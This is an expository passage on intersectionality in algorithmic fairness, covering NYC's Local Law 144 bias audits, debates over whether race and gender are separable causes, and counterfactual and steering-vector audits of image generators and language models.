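Context also determines how to define the groups. Wang criticizes a test of language models that compares people over 60 with younger people, because US law on age discrimination in employment protects people from about 40. Another benchmark applied stereotypes about particular groups to all the groups, so it treated "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype because people say it about women. This method adds items to a benchmark, but many of them measure nothing useful.

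Wang gives the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. An auditor might check that it treats students the same regardless of gender, that its word problems suit students from different cultures, and that it neither gives teenagers inappropriate material nor talks down to adults. Learning ability is probably the most relevant axis, while sexual orientation and marital status may not matter much. Wang would add combinations of these axes when the auditor has a specific hypothesis about them. If a group is too small for statistical analysis, interviews and other qualitative evidence can help.

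This largely answers the charge that the choice of groups is arbitrary, because an auditor can defend such a list and critics can dispute it. It works less well for finding unexpected failures. An auditor who assumed that Black women fare worst in hiring might not have checked Black men separately, though they often fared worse in the audits of language models. The two papers also give somewhat different advice, since Wang and colleagues would evaluate the most detailed groups available, while Wang would not test every available group.

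An auditor can combine them by publishing a list of groups in advance, with reasons, and drawing firm conclusions only about those groups. The auditor could then search more broadly for other failures and confirm any on new data. This would still leave out people whom the dataset never recorded, as in Kong's scanner example. Who writes the list also matters, because a developer has an interest in leaving out groups that might reveal a problem. Even when there is a good reason to test a group, the data may include too few of its members to measure it reliably.

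### New York City's Local Law 144

A New York City regulation sets the groups that bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools must cover. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

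DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires results for each sex, for each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. For each category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for the category / selection rate for the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people in the category who score above the median for all applicants. The rule sets no minimum ratio and does not require confidence intervals.

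In DCWP's worked example, a tool assesses 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. It selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2 percent, the highest rate of any combination. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2 percent, so their impact ratio is 41.2/52.2 = 0.789. No other ratio in the example falls below the four-fifths mark that US regulators use. The lowest ratio in the tables for sex alone and race alone is 0.84, so this shortfall does not appear in them.

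One more selection would have raised the ratio for Native American women to 0.90. If the tool had selected them at the same rate as white men, there would still have been about a 25 percent chance of seven or fewer selections. The evidence of a disparity is therefore even weaker than in Moore, where the corresponding probability for first-level supervisors was about 17 percent. If the minimum is four-fifths of white men's rate, the tool would pass the optimist's test for this group and fail the pessimist's.

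The auditor may also leave this ratio out. DCWP allows auditors to exclude a category from the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and Native American women make up 0.7 percent. Native American men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are also below the limit. The auditor must justify each exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

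A percentage is a poor criterion for excluding groups, as it was for weighting gaps by group size. DCWP's other example has only 168 applicants. Four of them, or 2.4 percent, are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor can't exclude this group, and it ties for the highest scoring rate because three of the four men scored above the median. In a dataset as large as pymetrics' 4.2 million applications, an auditor could exclude a category with 80,000. A minimum number of people would make more sense, as would reporting an uncertainty interval around every ratio. Wang points out that percentages also vary by place. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3 percent of the US population but 22 percent of Alaska's.

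DCWP lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, despite the risk of masking seen in the pymetrics results. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so an employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview can avoid the audit.

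Few employers appear to have published audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. That does not show how many broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which employers use a covered tool. Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that DCWP had received only two in the law's first two years. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

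## Whether race and gender can be treated as separate variables

New York City's bias audits compare groups of real applicants. A counterfactual test, such as swapping the name on a résumé, instead assumes separability, meaning that race can change while gender stays fixed, and gender can change while race stays fixed.

Suppose a function *f* determines an outcome *Y* from race *R*, gender *G* and everything else that matters, *X*:

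*Y* = *f*(*R*, *G*, *X*)

The effect of race on a Black woman's outcome is then:

*f*(Black, woman, *X*) − *f*(white, woman, *X*)

This difference measures the effect of race only if changing race (*R*) does not also change gender (*G*) or *X*, and if "woman" refers to the same thing in both terms. If it doesn't, gender changes even though the word stays the same. Engineers mostly worry about the first condition, while philosophers debate the second.

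### Where the assumption enters practice

Name swaps are the most familiar case. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* takes as its model an experiment by Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues, in which professors evaluated identical applications for a lab manager job under the name John or Jennifer and favored John. The résumé audits of language models use the same design. But as Wang points out, there is no default "Black" name without a gender, so an auditor who uses first names always measures the effect of race among men or among women.

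Researchers treat race and gender as separate variables when they edit the skin tone of a face in a photograph, or ask an image generator for a "female" doctor and then a "male" one. Causal diagrams often contain one point for race and another for gender, each with its own arrows. Instead of editing the input, some auditors now shift a language model's internal state along a direction that represents gender or race.

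### Race and gender as causes

Philosophers of science have given the clearest defense of this approach. In *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) start from social scientists' complaint that it is hard to draw testable predictions from the theory. They propose expressing some of its claims in causal graphs, where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances.

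In a graph of hiring, arrows run from race and from gender to the employer's decision. The arrows alone don't show whether the two effects add up. That depends on the equation behind them, for example:

*Y* = *a* + *bR* + *cG* + *dRG* + error

Suppose being Black rather than white changes an applicant's outcome by *b* among men and by *b* + *d* among women. The effect of race then depends on gender if *d* is not zero, which can be tested against data.

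The same equation works for other attributes. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva describe an experiment in which each participant recommended a starting salary for one of four applicants for an assistant store manager job. Participants recommended less for the straight Black man and the gay white man than for the straight white man, but no less for the gay Black man. If *R* stands for being Black and *G* for being gay, then *b* and *c* are both negative, and *d* is positive and about as large as the two penalties combined.

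Bright and colleagues also consider a stronger claim, that belonging to an intersectional group starts a causal process that is absent for everyone else. Belonging to such a group can also stop a process that operates for others. For example, domestic violence might lead many women to call the police, but Crenshaw wrote about undocumented women in the US who did not report it because they feared deportation.

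The best data for testing such claims come from experiments that randomly assign signals of both race and gender, so that researchers can compare all four combinations. With survey data, researchers must also assume that they have measured everything that influences both group membership and the outcome, and they must choose carefully which variables to adjust for. For instance, comparing only people in the same occupation removes any effect that race or gender has through the choice of occupation.

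Some statisticians, notably Paul Holland, object that race can't be a cause because no experimenter can assign it to a person. Bright and colleagues defend treating demographic categories as causes, and the literature they draw on offers two replies. First, James Woodward's theory of causation requires that a change in the cause be well defined, but not that anyone be able to make it, so the Moon can cause tides although nobody can move it. Second, experimenters can vary what an employer believes about an applicant, as Moss-Racusin and colleagues did.

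In *Social Dependence*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that other people's perceptions only partly explain how a social category affects someone's life. Her example is Sunita, a Dalit woman in India whose caste restricts whom she can marry. Other people's perceptions matter, but they perceive Sunita as Dalit because she was born into that category, and Bernstein thinks Sunita's membership in it explains her prospects better than their perceptions do. Bernstein adds that social constructions can have effects, as money plainly does.

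These replies make a good case that race can be a cause, but they don't show that race and gender are separate causes, since the same graph could contain a single variable with four values, one for each combination of race and gender.

### Causal models for ranking

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) applies causal models to rankings such as search results and college admissions lists. The method estimates the score each candidate would have received as a member of the same reference group, then ranks everyone by those scores.

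Suppose a moving company ranks applicants by a lifting test plus an interview. According to the causal model, the interviewer gives Black applicants 2 points fewer than otherwise identical white applicants, women 3 points fewer than men, and Black women a further 4 points fewer on top of both penalties. With white men as the reference group, the method adds 9 points to a Black woman's interview score. If the model had no interaction between race and gender, the method would add only 5 points.

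The company must also decide whether the lifting test is a fair measure of the job. If it considers strength a legitimate requirement, the method leaves differences in lifting alone, even those related to gender. If it considers the test a poor measure, the method corrects those differences too. Yang and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, because users have to state their assumptions openly. They tested the method on real and synthetic data under different assumptions about the causal structure. But two companies with the same applicants and different diagrams may produce different rankings, and they often can't tell from the data which diagram is right.

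The method changes race and gender together when it moves a Black woman to the reference group, so it only needs to separate the two of them from everything else about her, including her strength and work history, and not from each other.

### Why an interaction does not settle the question

A large interaction between race and gender doesn't imply that they are inseparable, though researchers sometimes take it as evidence that they are. US wages illustrate this. Gasdaglis and Madva reproduce the 2013 figures as percentages of white men's wages.

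| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 78 |
| Black | 75.1 | 64 |

Adding the separate gaps would put Black women at 53.1 percent, and multiplying them would give 58.6 percent. Black women's actual wages were higher than either prediction, so race and gender interact on both the additive and multiplicative scales. The gender gap was 22 points among white workers and 11.1 among Black workers. Gasdaglis and Madva quote the sociologists Emily Greenman and Yu Xie, who conclude from similar data that there is no pure "gender effect" or "race effect" on US earnings.

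An analyst can describe the table in two ways. One is to start at 100, subtract 24.9 for being Black and 22 for being a woman, and add 10.9 for being both. The other is to list the average for each of the four groups. Both fit the table perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help choose between them.

Someone who believes race and gender are separate variables can accept that gender has no single effect, because variables can interact and still be changed separately. Fertilizer does little for a plant that gets no water, for example, yet a farmer can easily change one without the other. Conversely, the effects of race and gender on some outcome might add up exactly even if nobody could make sense of changing one alone. The many additive results from health research and opinion surveys are therefore not evidence that race and gender are separable.

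### Gender that already has a race

One argument against separability is that gender is racialized, meaning that what it is to be a woman in a given society depends on one's race. Gasdaglis and Madva quote the writer bell hooks on *The Feminine Mystique*, Betty Friedan's 1963 book about housewives who wanted careers. hooks objected that Friedan presented the problems of well-off white women as those of all American women, when more than a third of women already had jobs. If being a woman partly meant being expected to stay at home, it meant something different for many Black women. Changing a woman's race would then also change the expectations she faced as a woman.

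*The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited* (Lawford-Smith and Phelan, 2022) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman as saying that she could not point to a "woman part" of herself that was not also a "white part".

Lawford-Smith and Phelan are not persuaded by examples of this kind. Crenshaw wrote that Black women had to work outside the home far more often than white women and so could not meet norms of femininity such as delicacy. Lawford-Smith and Phelan analyze this as two familiar problems, with racism causing the poverty that forced the women to work and sexism imposing the norm they then failed to meet.

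Their analysis works if people hold Black and white women to the same norm, but some evidence suggests that they don't always. Gasdaglis and Madva cite research in which white women who led in a dominant style were penalized for it, while Black women in some contexts were not. Other research found that Black women leaders were penalized for seeming too nurturing. In these settings, at least, the norm for how a woman should lead appears to have depended on her race.

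Lawford-Smith and Phelan accept two examples as more than the sum of racism and sexism. In the documentary *On the Record*, several Black women explain that they were reluctant to report a Black man for sexual assault because doing so would feed stereotypes about Black men. The other example is a myth, described by Angela Davis, that cast enslaved Black women as domineering "matriarchs" who deprived Black men of their place in the family. Lawford-Smith and Phelan think this stereotype would have been hard to predict from general knowledge about racism and sexism.

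### Features that make up a category

A different objection concerns sex alone. Causal diagrams usually draw a person's interests, career and habits as effects of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many of these supposed effects partly constitute sex as a social category. They compare sex with religion. Accepting Catholic doctrine and taking part in Catholic practices are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it, so an analyst who removed them all would have nothing left to call "Catholic".

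Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, a gap that arose largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reproduce a diagram from a textbook by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modeling, with arrows from sex to career objectives and to choice of department. An analyst can use such a diagram to estimate whether Berkeley would have admitted a woman if she had been a man applying to the same department.

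That calculation assumes modularity, meaning that the analyst can change or remove one arrow without altering the rest of the diagram. "Sex" must keep its meaning and its other effects even if it no longer influences what people study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that social expectations about suitable work are part of what sex means, so in a society without them, the variable labeled "sex" would stand for something else. They would rather ask how the social meaning of a group would change if such features changed.

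During the 2008 campaign, people often called Barack Obama "articulate", which many heard as condescending. Bernstein thinks that judging whether they would have said it if he were not Black requires imagining changes not only to his skin color but also to his name, how he presented himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago. The more of these a test changes, the harder it becomes to say what caused any difference in the result.

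Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strong against questions about whole societies but weaker against questions about one decision. If one woman had applied to a different department, the social meaning of sex would have barely changed, so an analyst can treat that meaning as fixed. Swapping the name on one résumé is an even smaller change.

### Which category comes first

If race and gender are not separate variables, philosophers still have to explain how they relate to the combined category. Bernstein (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, rules out several explanations. Inseparability can't mean that nobody can imagine one attribute without the other, since a Black woman can easily imagine not being a woman. It also can't mean that the attributes always occur together, because many women are not Black.

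Bernstein then considers two pictures of how categories combine. In the first, they are like eggs baked into a cake, which do not survive as eggs. In the second, they are like beams in a house, which remain beams. She prefers the second picture because Black women are still women and still Black, and because people need the broader categories to explain what women have in common. This could mean that the two categories merely interact, but she thinks that account is too weak for theorists who hold that race and gender help to create each other.

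She herself holds that the combined category is more fundamental than its parts. She argues that being a Black woman explains being Black and being a woman, just as a circle seems more basic than the two semicircles into which someone might divide it. She gives the example of norms about Black women's hair, which reveal something about the norms for Black people and the norms for women.

Lawford-Smith and Phelan answer that researchers cannot work back from the combined category to its parts. If the oppression of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, studying that oppression is not enough to isolate the sexism. If "women's oppression" instead means everything that happens to Black women, white women, working-class women and so on, it includes a great deal of racism and class prejudice. To pick out only the part that concerns gender, researchers must already know what oppression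 as a woman is, and then they have little reason to start from the combined category.

This seems the better side of the exchange. Statisticians have a similar problem when they calculate a gender effect from four group averages, because the result depends on how they weight the groups, which the averages don't determine. Lawford-Smith and Phelan also note that the most useful explanation may not be literally true, since scientists often use simplifications they know are false. But their argument doesn't establish that the single categories come first either. They conclude only that feminism shouldn't replace its focus on sex with an intersectional focus, though it might add one.

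In *Social Dependence*, Bernstein offers a test for when the combined category is the right cause to name. A bird trained to peck at pink objects pecks at a fuchsia one. The cause is that the object is pink, because "colored" is too broad and "fuchsia" too narrow. Similarly, if a company refuses to promote a worker but would have promoted her had she been a white woman or a Black man, the cause is that she is a Black woman. Bernstein applies this test to *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. In her summary, the court rejects the claims because the company had promoted other women and Black men, but that description is closer to *DeGraffenreid*.

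The test changes one attribute at a time, so even a philosopher who treats the combined category as more basic than its parts relies on swaps that seem impossible if race and gender are inseparable. Bernstein recognizes this. She argues that some swaps do describe impossible situations, but that statements about them can still be true or false.

Bernstein also gives a case that passes the test but is not, in her view, intersectional oppression. Jacquise, a Black man who uses a wheelchair, is trying to enter a building. A guard who is suspicious of Black men turns him away from the accessible front door, and the side door has no wheelchair access. A white man in a wheelchair could use the front door, and a Black man who can walk could use the side door. In a statistical model this is as strong an interaction as possible, since only people with both attributes fail to get in, but Bernstein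 sees two separate obstacles that happen to affect the same person. Crenshaw might disagree, because in her analogy of a road intersection, cars from several directions can together cause one injury. An interaction in the data doesn't show which kind of process produced it.

Gasdaglis and Madva try to avoid the dispute. They argue that if race can't be understood apart from gender, then neither can be understood apart from class, disability, age and so on without end, so any general theory that makes combined categories basic has no principled place to stop dividing them. They propose to treat intersectionality as a regulative ideal, a rule that guides inquiry. Researchers would treat existing categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing", then find out case by case which ones matter.

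Treating intersectionality as a rule for inquiry is probably the most useful position for people who build or audit models, because they can then assume that race and gender are separable for one task and drop that assumption for another. The drawback is that a rule can't be true or false, so predictions have to come from the specific hypotheses that researchers form by following it.

### Changing one attribute in generated images

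A researcher can test whether attributes are separate in an image generator by requesting a change in one and counting what else changes. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* used an existing method to diversify Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of people in 26 occupations. The method targeted eight kinds of bias one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and emotion. It usually reduced the targeted bias, but in more than 29 percent of cases it made other biases worse.

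The researchers built a tool to predict such side effects, which they had first presented in *BiasConnect* (2025). It generates 48 images for an ordinary prompt and for each variation, such as "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female" worker. A second model then answers multiple-choice questions about who is in each picture. The tool measures how far the answers are from a target, by default equal shares, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every image is the same. The effect of correcting one axis on another is:

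sensitivity = bias before − bias after

If 30 percent of a generator's athletes are women, the bias is 0.4. If asking for ethnically diverse athletes lowers that share to 10 percent, the bias rises to 0.8 and the sensitivity is −0.40. The researchers found a sensitivity of −0.40 for athletes because South Asian athletes appeared mostly as men. Some side effects were welcome. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed librarians in informal clothes, they looked happier and the range of emotions widened (+0.31).

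The predictions correlated at 0.65 with what happened after a real correction, so they are useful but far from exact. They are also sensitive to mistakes by the model that answers the questions. Changing 5 percent of its answers at random changed the scores by 10 percent. The choice of target matters even more. Replacing the target of equal shares with the mix found in 48 real photos of computer programmers changed one generator's score for correcting clothing from +0.88 to −0.79.

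Most of these side effects happen because the prompt doesn't specify the other attribute. The problem largely disappears when a user specifies both, for example by asking for a South Asian woman playing sports. The results therefore show that generators associate ethnicity with gender, but not that the two are inseparable. The researchers' correction method uses this association by choosing the axis whose correction most reduces bias on the others. It reached a lower average bias than the older method (0.33 against 0.52) with fewer corrections per prompt (2.38 against 3.15).

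Other side effects are harder to prevent. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* reports that changing a person's ethnicity in an image generator's prompt can also change their emotion, posture and apparent social status. A user could specify these in the prompt too, but it is unclear whether they are side effects or part of how the generator represents ethnicity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same question about sex.

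### Steering a language model's internal state

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed an attribute inside the model instead of in the text. They used steering vectors, which are directions in the model's internal representation of a text that correspond to concepts. They derived a gender vector from sentences containing gender stereotypes and a race vector from texts in African American and mainstream white English.

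For each test case, they removed or neutralized explicit mentions of the attribute. They then replaced the existing component of the model's internal state along the vector with a chosen amount, from −1 at one end of the concept to 1 at the other. The slope of the output against that amount measures how much the model depends on the concept.

In one task, models judged the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. Stating the applicant's gender barely affected Llama 3.1 8B, which rated women 0.7 percentage points less likely than men to be bad risks. Steering produced a gap of 5.1 points in the same direction. Strongly gendered first names produced a gap of 4.3 points, so the dependence on gender revealed by steering was real, even though it barely showed when gender was stated explicitly.

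In another task, models decided whether to convict a defendant based only on a transcript of something the defendant had said. The table shows the increase in conviction rate, in percentage points, when the researchers changed the signal from white to Black.

| Model | Race stated | Dialect changed | Race vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.4 | −1.4 | +3.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −7.8 | −0.3 | +6.6 |
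| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6.4 | −1.9 | +2.3 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | −14.7 | +2.9 | +19.7 |

All four models convicted less often when the prompt described the defendant as Black, and more often when the researchers steered the models toward "Black". Both methods change only the defendant's race, yet they show bias in opposite directions. Cyberey and colleagues suspect that the models often associate a text with a different group than its label indicates. Steering with vectors from a second dataset shifted convictions in the same direction as the first, but for Saul 7B the effect fell from 19.7 points to 4.6.

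To see whether steering has side effects, the researchers measured how much of the variation in credit ratings came from factors such as credit history and length of employment. Steering gender changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. So steering separated gender from financial information better than names did.

The main results do not include the most important check here, whether steering gender also shifts race. Researchers could compare the direction from white women to Black women in the model's internal state with the direction from white men to Black men. If race were separable from gender in the model, the two directions would be nearly the same. Earlier work on embeddings found "female" words closer to white women's names than to Black women's, which gives some reason to expect a difference. Cyberey and colleagues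 acknowledge that treating race and gender as single lines between two poles greatly oversimplifies both, and that a single direction can't capture every concept.

### Axes that are not interchangeable

Wang criticizes a related habit in papers on fair machine learning, which often write *A* for "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and apply the same method whichever attribute it is. This habit assumes that race and gender work the same way, which could be false even if they were separable, meaning that race could change without gender.

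Wang's clearest example of how race and gender differ is a benchmark that turned a stereotype about women in science into one about Asian people. Portraying Asian people as good at math repeats a harmful stereotype, while portraying women that way does not. The differences also go beyond stereotypes. Social scientists have long measured racial prejudice by asking people whether they would marry someone from another group, but that question can't measure a heterosexual man's prejudice against women. US neighborhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so a postal code can reveal a person's race but not their gender.

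US law also treats race and gender differently. Courts apply a stricter standard when a government uses race in a decision than when it uses gender, so a bias correction that uses gender may be lawful where the same correction using race is not. The Equal Pay Act covers pay gaps by sex but not by race.

Wang doesn't reject shared methods. A wage gap is worth measuring for any group, and borrowing a method can draw attention to a neglected axis such as disability. Wang asks researchers to justify each transfer, which seems a modest request. Wang also cites studies in which hate speech detectors designed for a particular axis or group outperformed general ones, which suggests that specialization can help.

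### What a counterfactual test can still establish

A name swap is informative even if race and gender are inseparable, because a name can be changed without changing the rest of the résumé. If a model lowers an applicant's score when the name changes from Claire to Lakisha, it has treated identical qualifications differently. That result does not depend on what race is, and it is often all that an employer or regulator needs to know.

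An auditor who tests a model by changing names should report the effect of a racial signal separately for women (Claire to Lakisha) and men (Brad to Darnell). Averaging the two into "the effect of race" relies on the disputed assumption that race can be separated from gender, and it can hide opposite effects in women and men. A better report would give results for all four combinations of race and gender and compare Black women directly with white men, which requires no claim about the effect of either attribute alone.

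A null result is much weaker evidence. An auditor who only stated the applicant's gender would have found almost no bias in Llama's credit ratings, but first names revealed a gap about six times as large. Trying several signals helps because a finding they agree on probably doesn't depend on one choice of words. If they disagree, as in the conviction task, the auditor should report each one separately.

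Counterfactual tests also miss discrimination that works through whatever they hold fixed. The seniority rule in DeGraffenreid passes such a test, because changing a woman's race or sex in her personnel file while keeping her hire date would not have saved her job. Detecting the harm requires comparing what happened to the groups and asking why Black women had the hire dates they did.

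## Disputes over what machine learning has taken from the theory

In DeGraffenreid, comparing layoffs across groups reveals the harm to Black women but does not explain it. Some scholars argue that machine learning research has mostly made only this kind of comparison, using Crenshaw's subgroups without her account of power.

### A review of 30 papers

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues tried to measure what machine learning research had left out of intersectionality theory. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers and narrowed them to 30 from AI venues, none later than 2022. The 30 include Gender Shades, *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* and Kong's critique of intersectional fairness.

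The reviewers took six tenets of intersectionality from a book by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge and wrote three or four questions for each. They counted a paper as engaging with a tenet if it answered at least one of that tenet's questions, even implicitly.

| Tenet | Papers engaging with it (percent) | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 97 | Does the paper consider combined social categories? |
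| Social inequality | 83 | Does it acknowledge what the work implies for inequality? |
| Social justice | 83 | Do the authors say that social justice motivates them? |
| Relationality | 60 | Does it discuss relationships between groups or structures? |
| Social context | 57 | Do the authors name their own social context? |
| Social power | 53 | Does it mention power? |

The 53 percent for power is a generous figure, because a paper passes if it mentions power at all, and 14 of the 30 papers do not. The 97 percent for complexity means little, because any paper that checks combined groups passes. If a paper must answer at least three questions to pass, the figure for relationality falls from 60 to 7 percent, or two papers.

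The reviewers' main conclusion, drawn from reading the papers rather than from counts, is that most reduce intersectionality to improving fairness metrics across demographic subgroups. In one paper, the researchers pursued "intersectional fairness" by joining a dataset's column for ethnicity to its column for marital status. Ovalle and colleagues consider even Gender Shades a study of intersecting subgroups, not a work on intersectionality.

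They also found that papers discussing power tend to attribute it to the AI system, as if the model itself oppressed people, and leave out the people who decided what the model is for. Several papers take standards such as the four-fifths rule from discrimination law, while citing the article in which Crenshaw showed how that law failed Black women.

Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 14 mentioned power, compared with 2 of the 8 papers that cited none. If citing made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so this is only modest evidence that reading the theory changes the work.

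Three annotators coded 11 of the papers, and on average all three agreed about five of the six tenets. Many of the other 19 may have had only one annotator. Some judgments look harsh. Ovalle and colleagues write that *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, by James Foulds and colleagues, mentions power only in its abstract. They also write that it cites no literature on intersectionality, but their own table records that it does. Foulds and colleagues also justified their metric partly by pointing to structural disadvantages such as racism and poverty.

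### Three projects and 17 criteria

Turcios, Smith and Boyd (2025), in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, turned the theory into five guidelines with 17 criteria and scored three projects against them. One was the study by Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky on how to choose groups and learn about small ones. Another was a series of workshops that used feminist theory to redesign machine learning systems. The third used word embeddings to study narratives from the nineteenth-century US South.

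The workshops met the criterion of acknowledging the work's wider effects on society, because the organizers had participants think about users unlike themselves. Wang and colleagues did not meet the criterion of treating identities as shaping one another, because they trained models on white women and Black men to make predictions about Black women.

That second verdict seems unfair. Wang and colleagues tested whether data on white women and Black men could stand in for data on Black women, rather than assuming that it could. A researcher who believes that race and gender shape each other should want that experiment.

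Turcios and colleagues made 48 judgments, excluding three criteria that did not apply to the workshops, and gave only one full pass, for the workshops' attention to wider effects. A standard that almost everything fails gives researchers little help in telling better work from worse. The two reviews also disagree about the projects they both cover. Ovalle and colleagues recommend the study by Wang and colleagues as an example of statistics that preserve each group's distinct history, and the workshops for examining the researchers' own position. Turcios and colleagues fault the study for compromising people's identities and the workshops for too little self-examination.

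The embedding study found that the narratives gave Black men more authority than white women. Turcios and colleagues reasonably object to some of the method, for instance because the documents span a century of changing language. But they also object that the result contradicts the lived experience of a marginalized group. If a conflict with what scholars already believe about power counts against a finding, they can't use data to correct the theory.

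### Identities and oppression

Kong argues more fully that the missing account of power matters. In Kong's view, Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism shape what their identities mean and how people live with them, not because they have two identities. People who think of intersectionality as combined identities will try to fix a biased model by adding more groups to the fairness check, whereas those who think of it as combined forms of oppression will ask how the bias got there.

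Kong illustrates the difference with Crenshaw's research on domestic violence. Programs designed around white middle-class women did little for many women of color, who stayed in abusive relationships partly because of poverty, child care, biased employers and a lack of services in their language. Counting clients by race, class and immigration status could show which women a program was failing, but not that it had no translated materials.

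Kong applies the same reasoning to the face software that Gender Shades tested. A common explanation for the software's errors is that the training data contained few pictures of Black women. Kong explains in several steps why there would be so few.

Companies often hire crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for low pay, to collect images. These workers live in a society that treats white people and men as the typical humans, so they could pick such faces without noticing. The developers who receive the images may not notice either, because they are mostly white men and few have studied the history of racism. Kong adds evidence from interviews with crowdworkers in Argentina and Venezuela, who risk losing access to the platform if they don't follow instructions, so a worker's apparent bias may come from the client. Nobody in this account intends to discriminate. The philosopher Iris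 Marion Young, whom Kong follows, thought that much oppression works this way, through ordinary people doing their jobs.

As an explanation of the errors in Gender Shades, this is a hypothesis. The vendors had not disclosed their training data, and Kong writes only that crowdworkers "could" have chosen more white and male faces. The steps also lead to different remedies. Recruiting different workers would help if the workers' own assumptions skew the data, but not if the client's instructions do. Several measurements that are absent from a subgroup audit would help to test the account:

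- whether collectors choose light-skinned and male faces more often than such faces appear in the pictures available to them;
- whether their choices change when the same workers get new instructions, or when new workers get the same instructions;
- how often development teams catch a skewed dataset before release, and whether training or the makeup of the team makes a difference;
- who has to submit to the finished system, and what an error costs them.

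The 2019 follow-up audit provides some indirect evidence. Microsoft had removed most of its errors on darker-skinned women, presumably without changing the labor market for crowdworkers, so a company can remove this kind of error while most of the structure that Kong describes stays in place. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had high error rates for this group. If the causes lie in how the industry normally works, one would expect the companies that auditors name to improve and others to repeat the mistake, though this pattern also fits the simpler explanation that companies fix errors that embarrass them.

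### Weak and strong fairness

Kong calls it weak fairness when developers find and remove a disparity in an existing algorithm. Strong fairness, in Kong's terms, means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. Kong considers equal error rates a step forward, but compares them to a band-aid if the system that produced the disparity remains.

The two kinds of fairness can require different decisions. Kong imagines a philosophy graduate program to which 30 white men and 3 Black women apply. An algorithm could equalize admission rates by admitting a third of each group, or ten white men and one Black woman. But by one estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. Kong argues that the algorithm may need to admit two or all three of the Black women to counter the conditions that keep them out. In 2023, a year after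 Kong's paper, the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American university that used such an algorithm would probably break the law.

Strong fairness also involves asking what a system is for. Kong raises this question about software that predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes. Courts can use high scores to keep people in jail longer, or to decide who most needs housing, work or drug treatment. The software can have equal error rates across groups in either case, but the consequences for a Black defendant are very different.

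Ovalle and colleagues credit Gender Shades with acknowledging that police subject Black communities to face recognition more often. Better accuracy for Black women would reduce false matches, but it might also encourage police to use the system more. An auditor who measures only the error rate would record an improvement whether or not police used it more. The number of people searched, stopped and wrongly arrested would better show whether Black women were better off.

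Some harms come from how a system portrays people rather than from what it distributes. Kong cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic sites, and that a search for unprofessional hairstyles returned pictures of Black women. Equalizing acceptance rates does not address this harm, because a search engine does not accept or reject applicants. An auditor can still measure it by counting how often each group appears in degrading results.

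### In defense of subgroup audits

Critics and defenders of subgroup audits disagree less than the criticism suggests. Ovalle and colleagues state that they do not reject subgroup fairness checks outright, and Kong calls a more even distribution of loan denials desirable. Kong's account of face software also starts from a subgroup audit, which provided the error rates that Kong explains.

An audit can expose a harm before anyone agrees on its cause. A customer who learned how often Face++ misclassified darker-skinned women could refuse to buy it without knowing what caused the errors.

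Other researchers insist that claims about oppression need checkable consequences. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson, who express parts of the theory as causal graphs, make the best case for this. They ask intersectional theorists to state what would be different if a claim about structures were false, which doesn't require giving up such claims. Kong's account of crowdworkers could meet that demand, but a general statement that racism and sexism are built into AI could not, at least until someone specifies which systems they are built into and through what steps.

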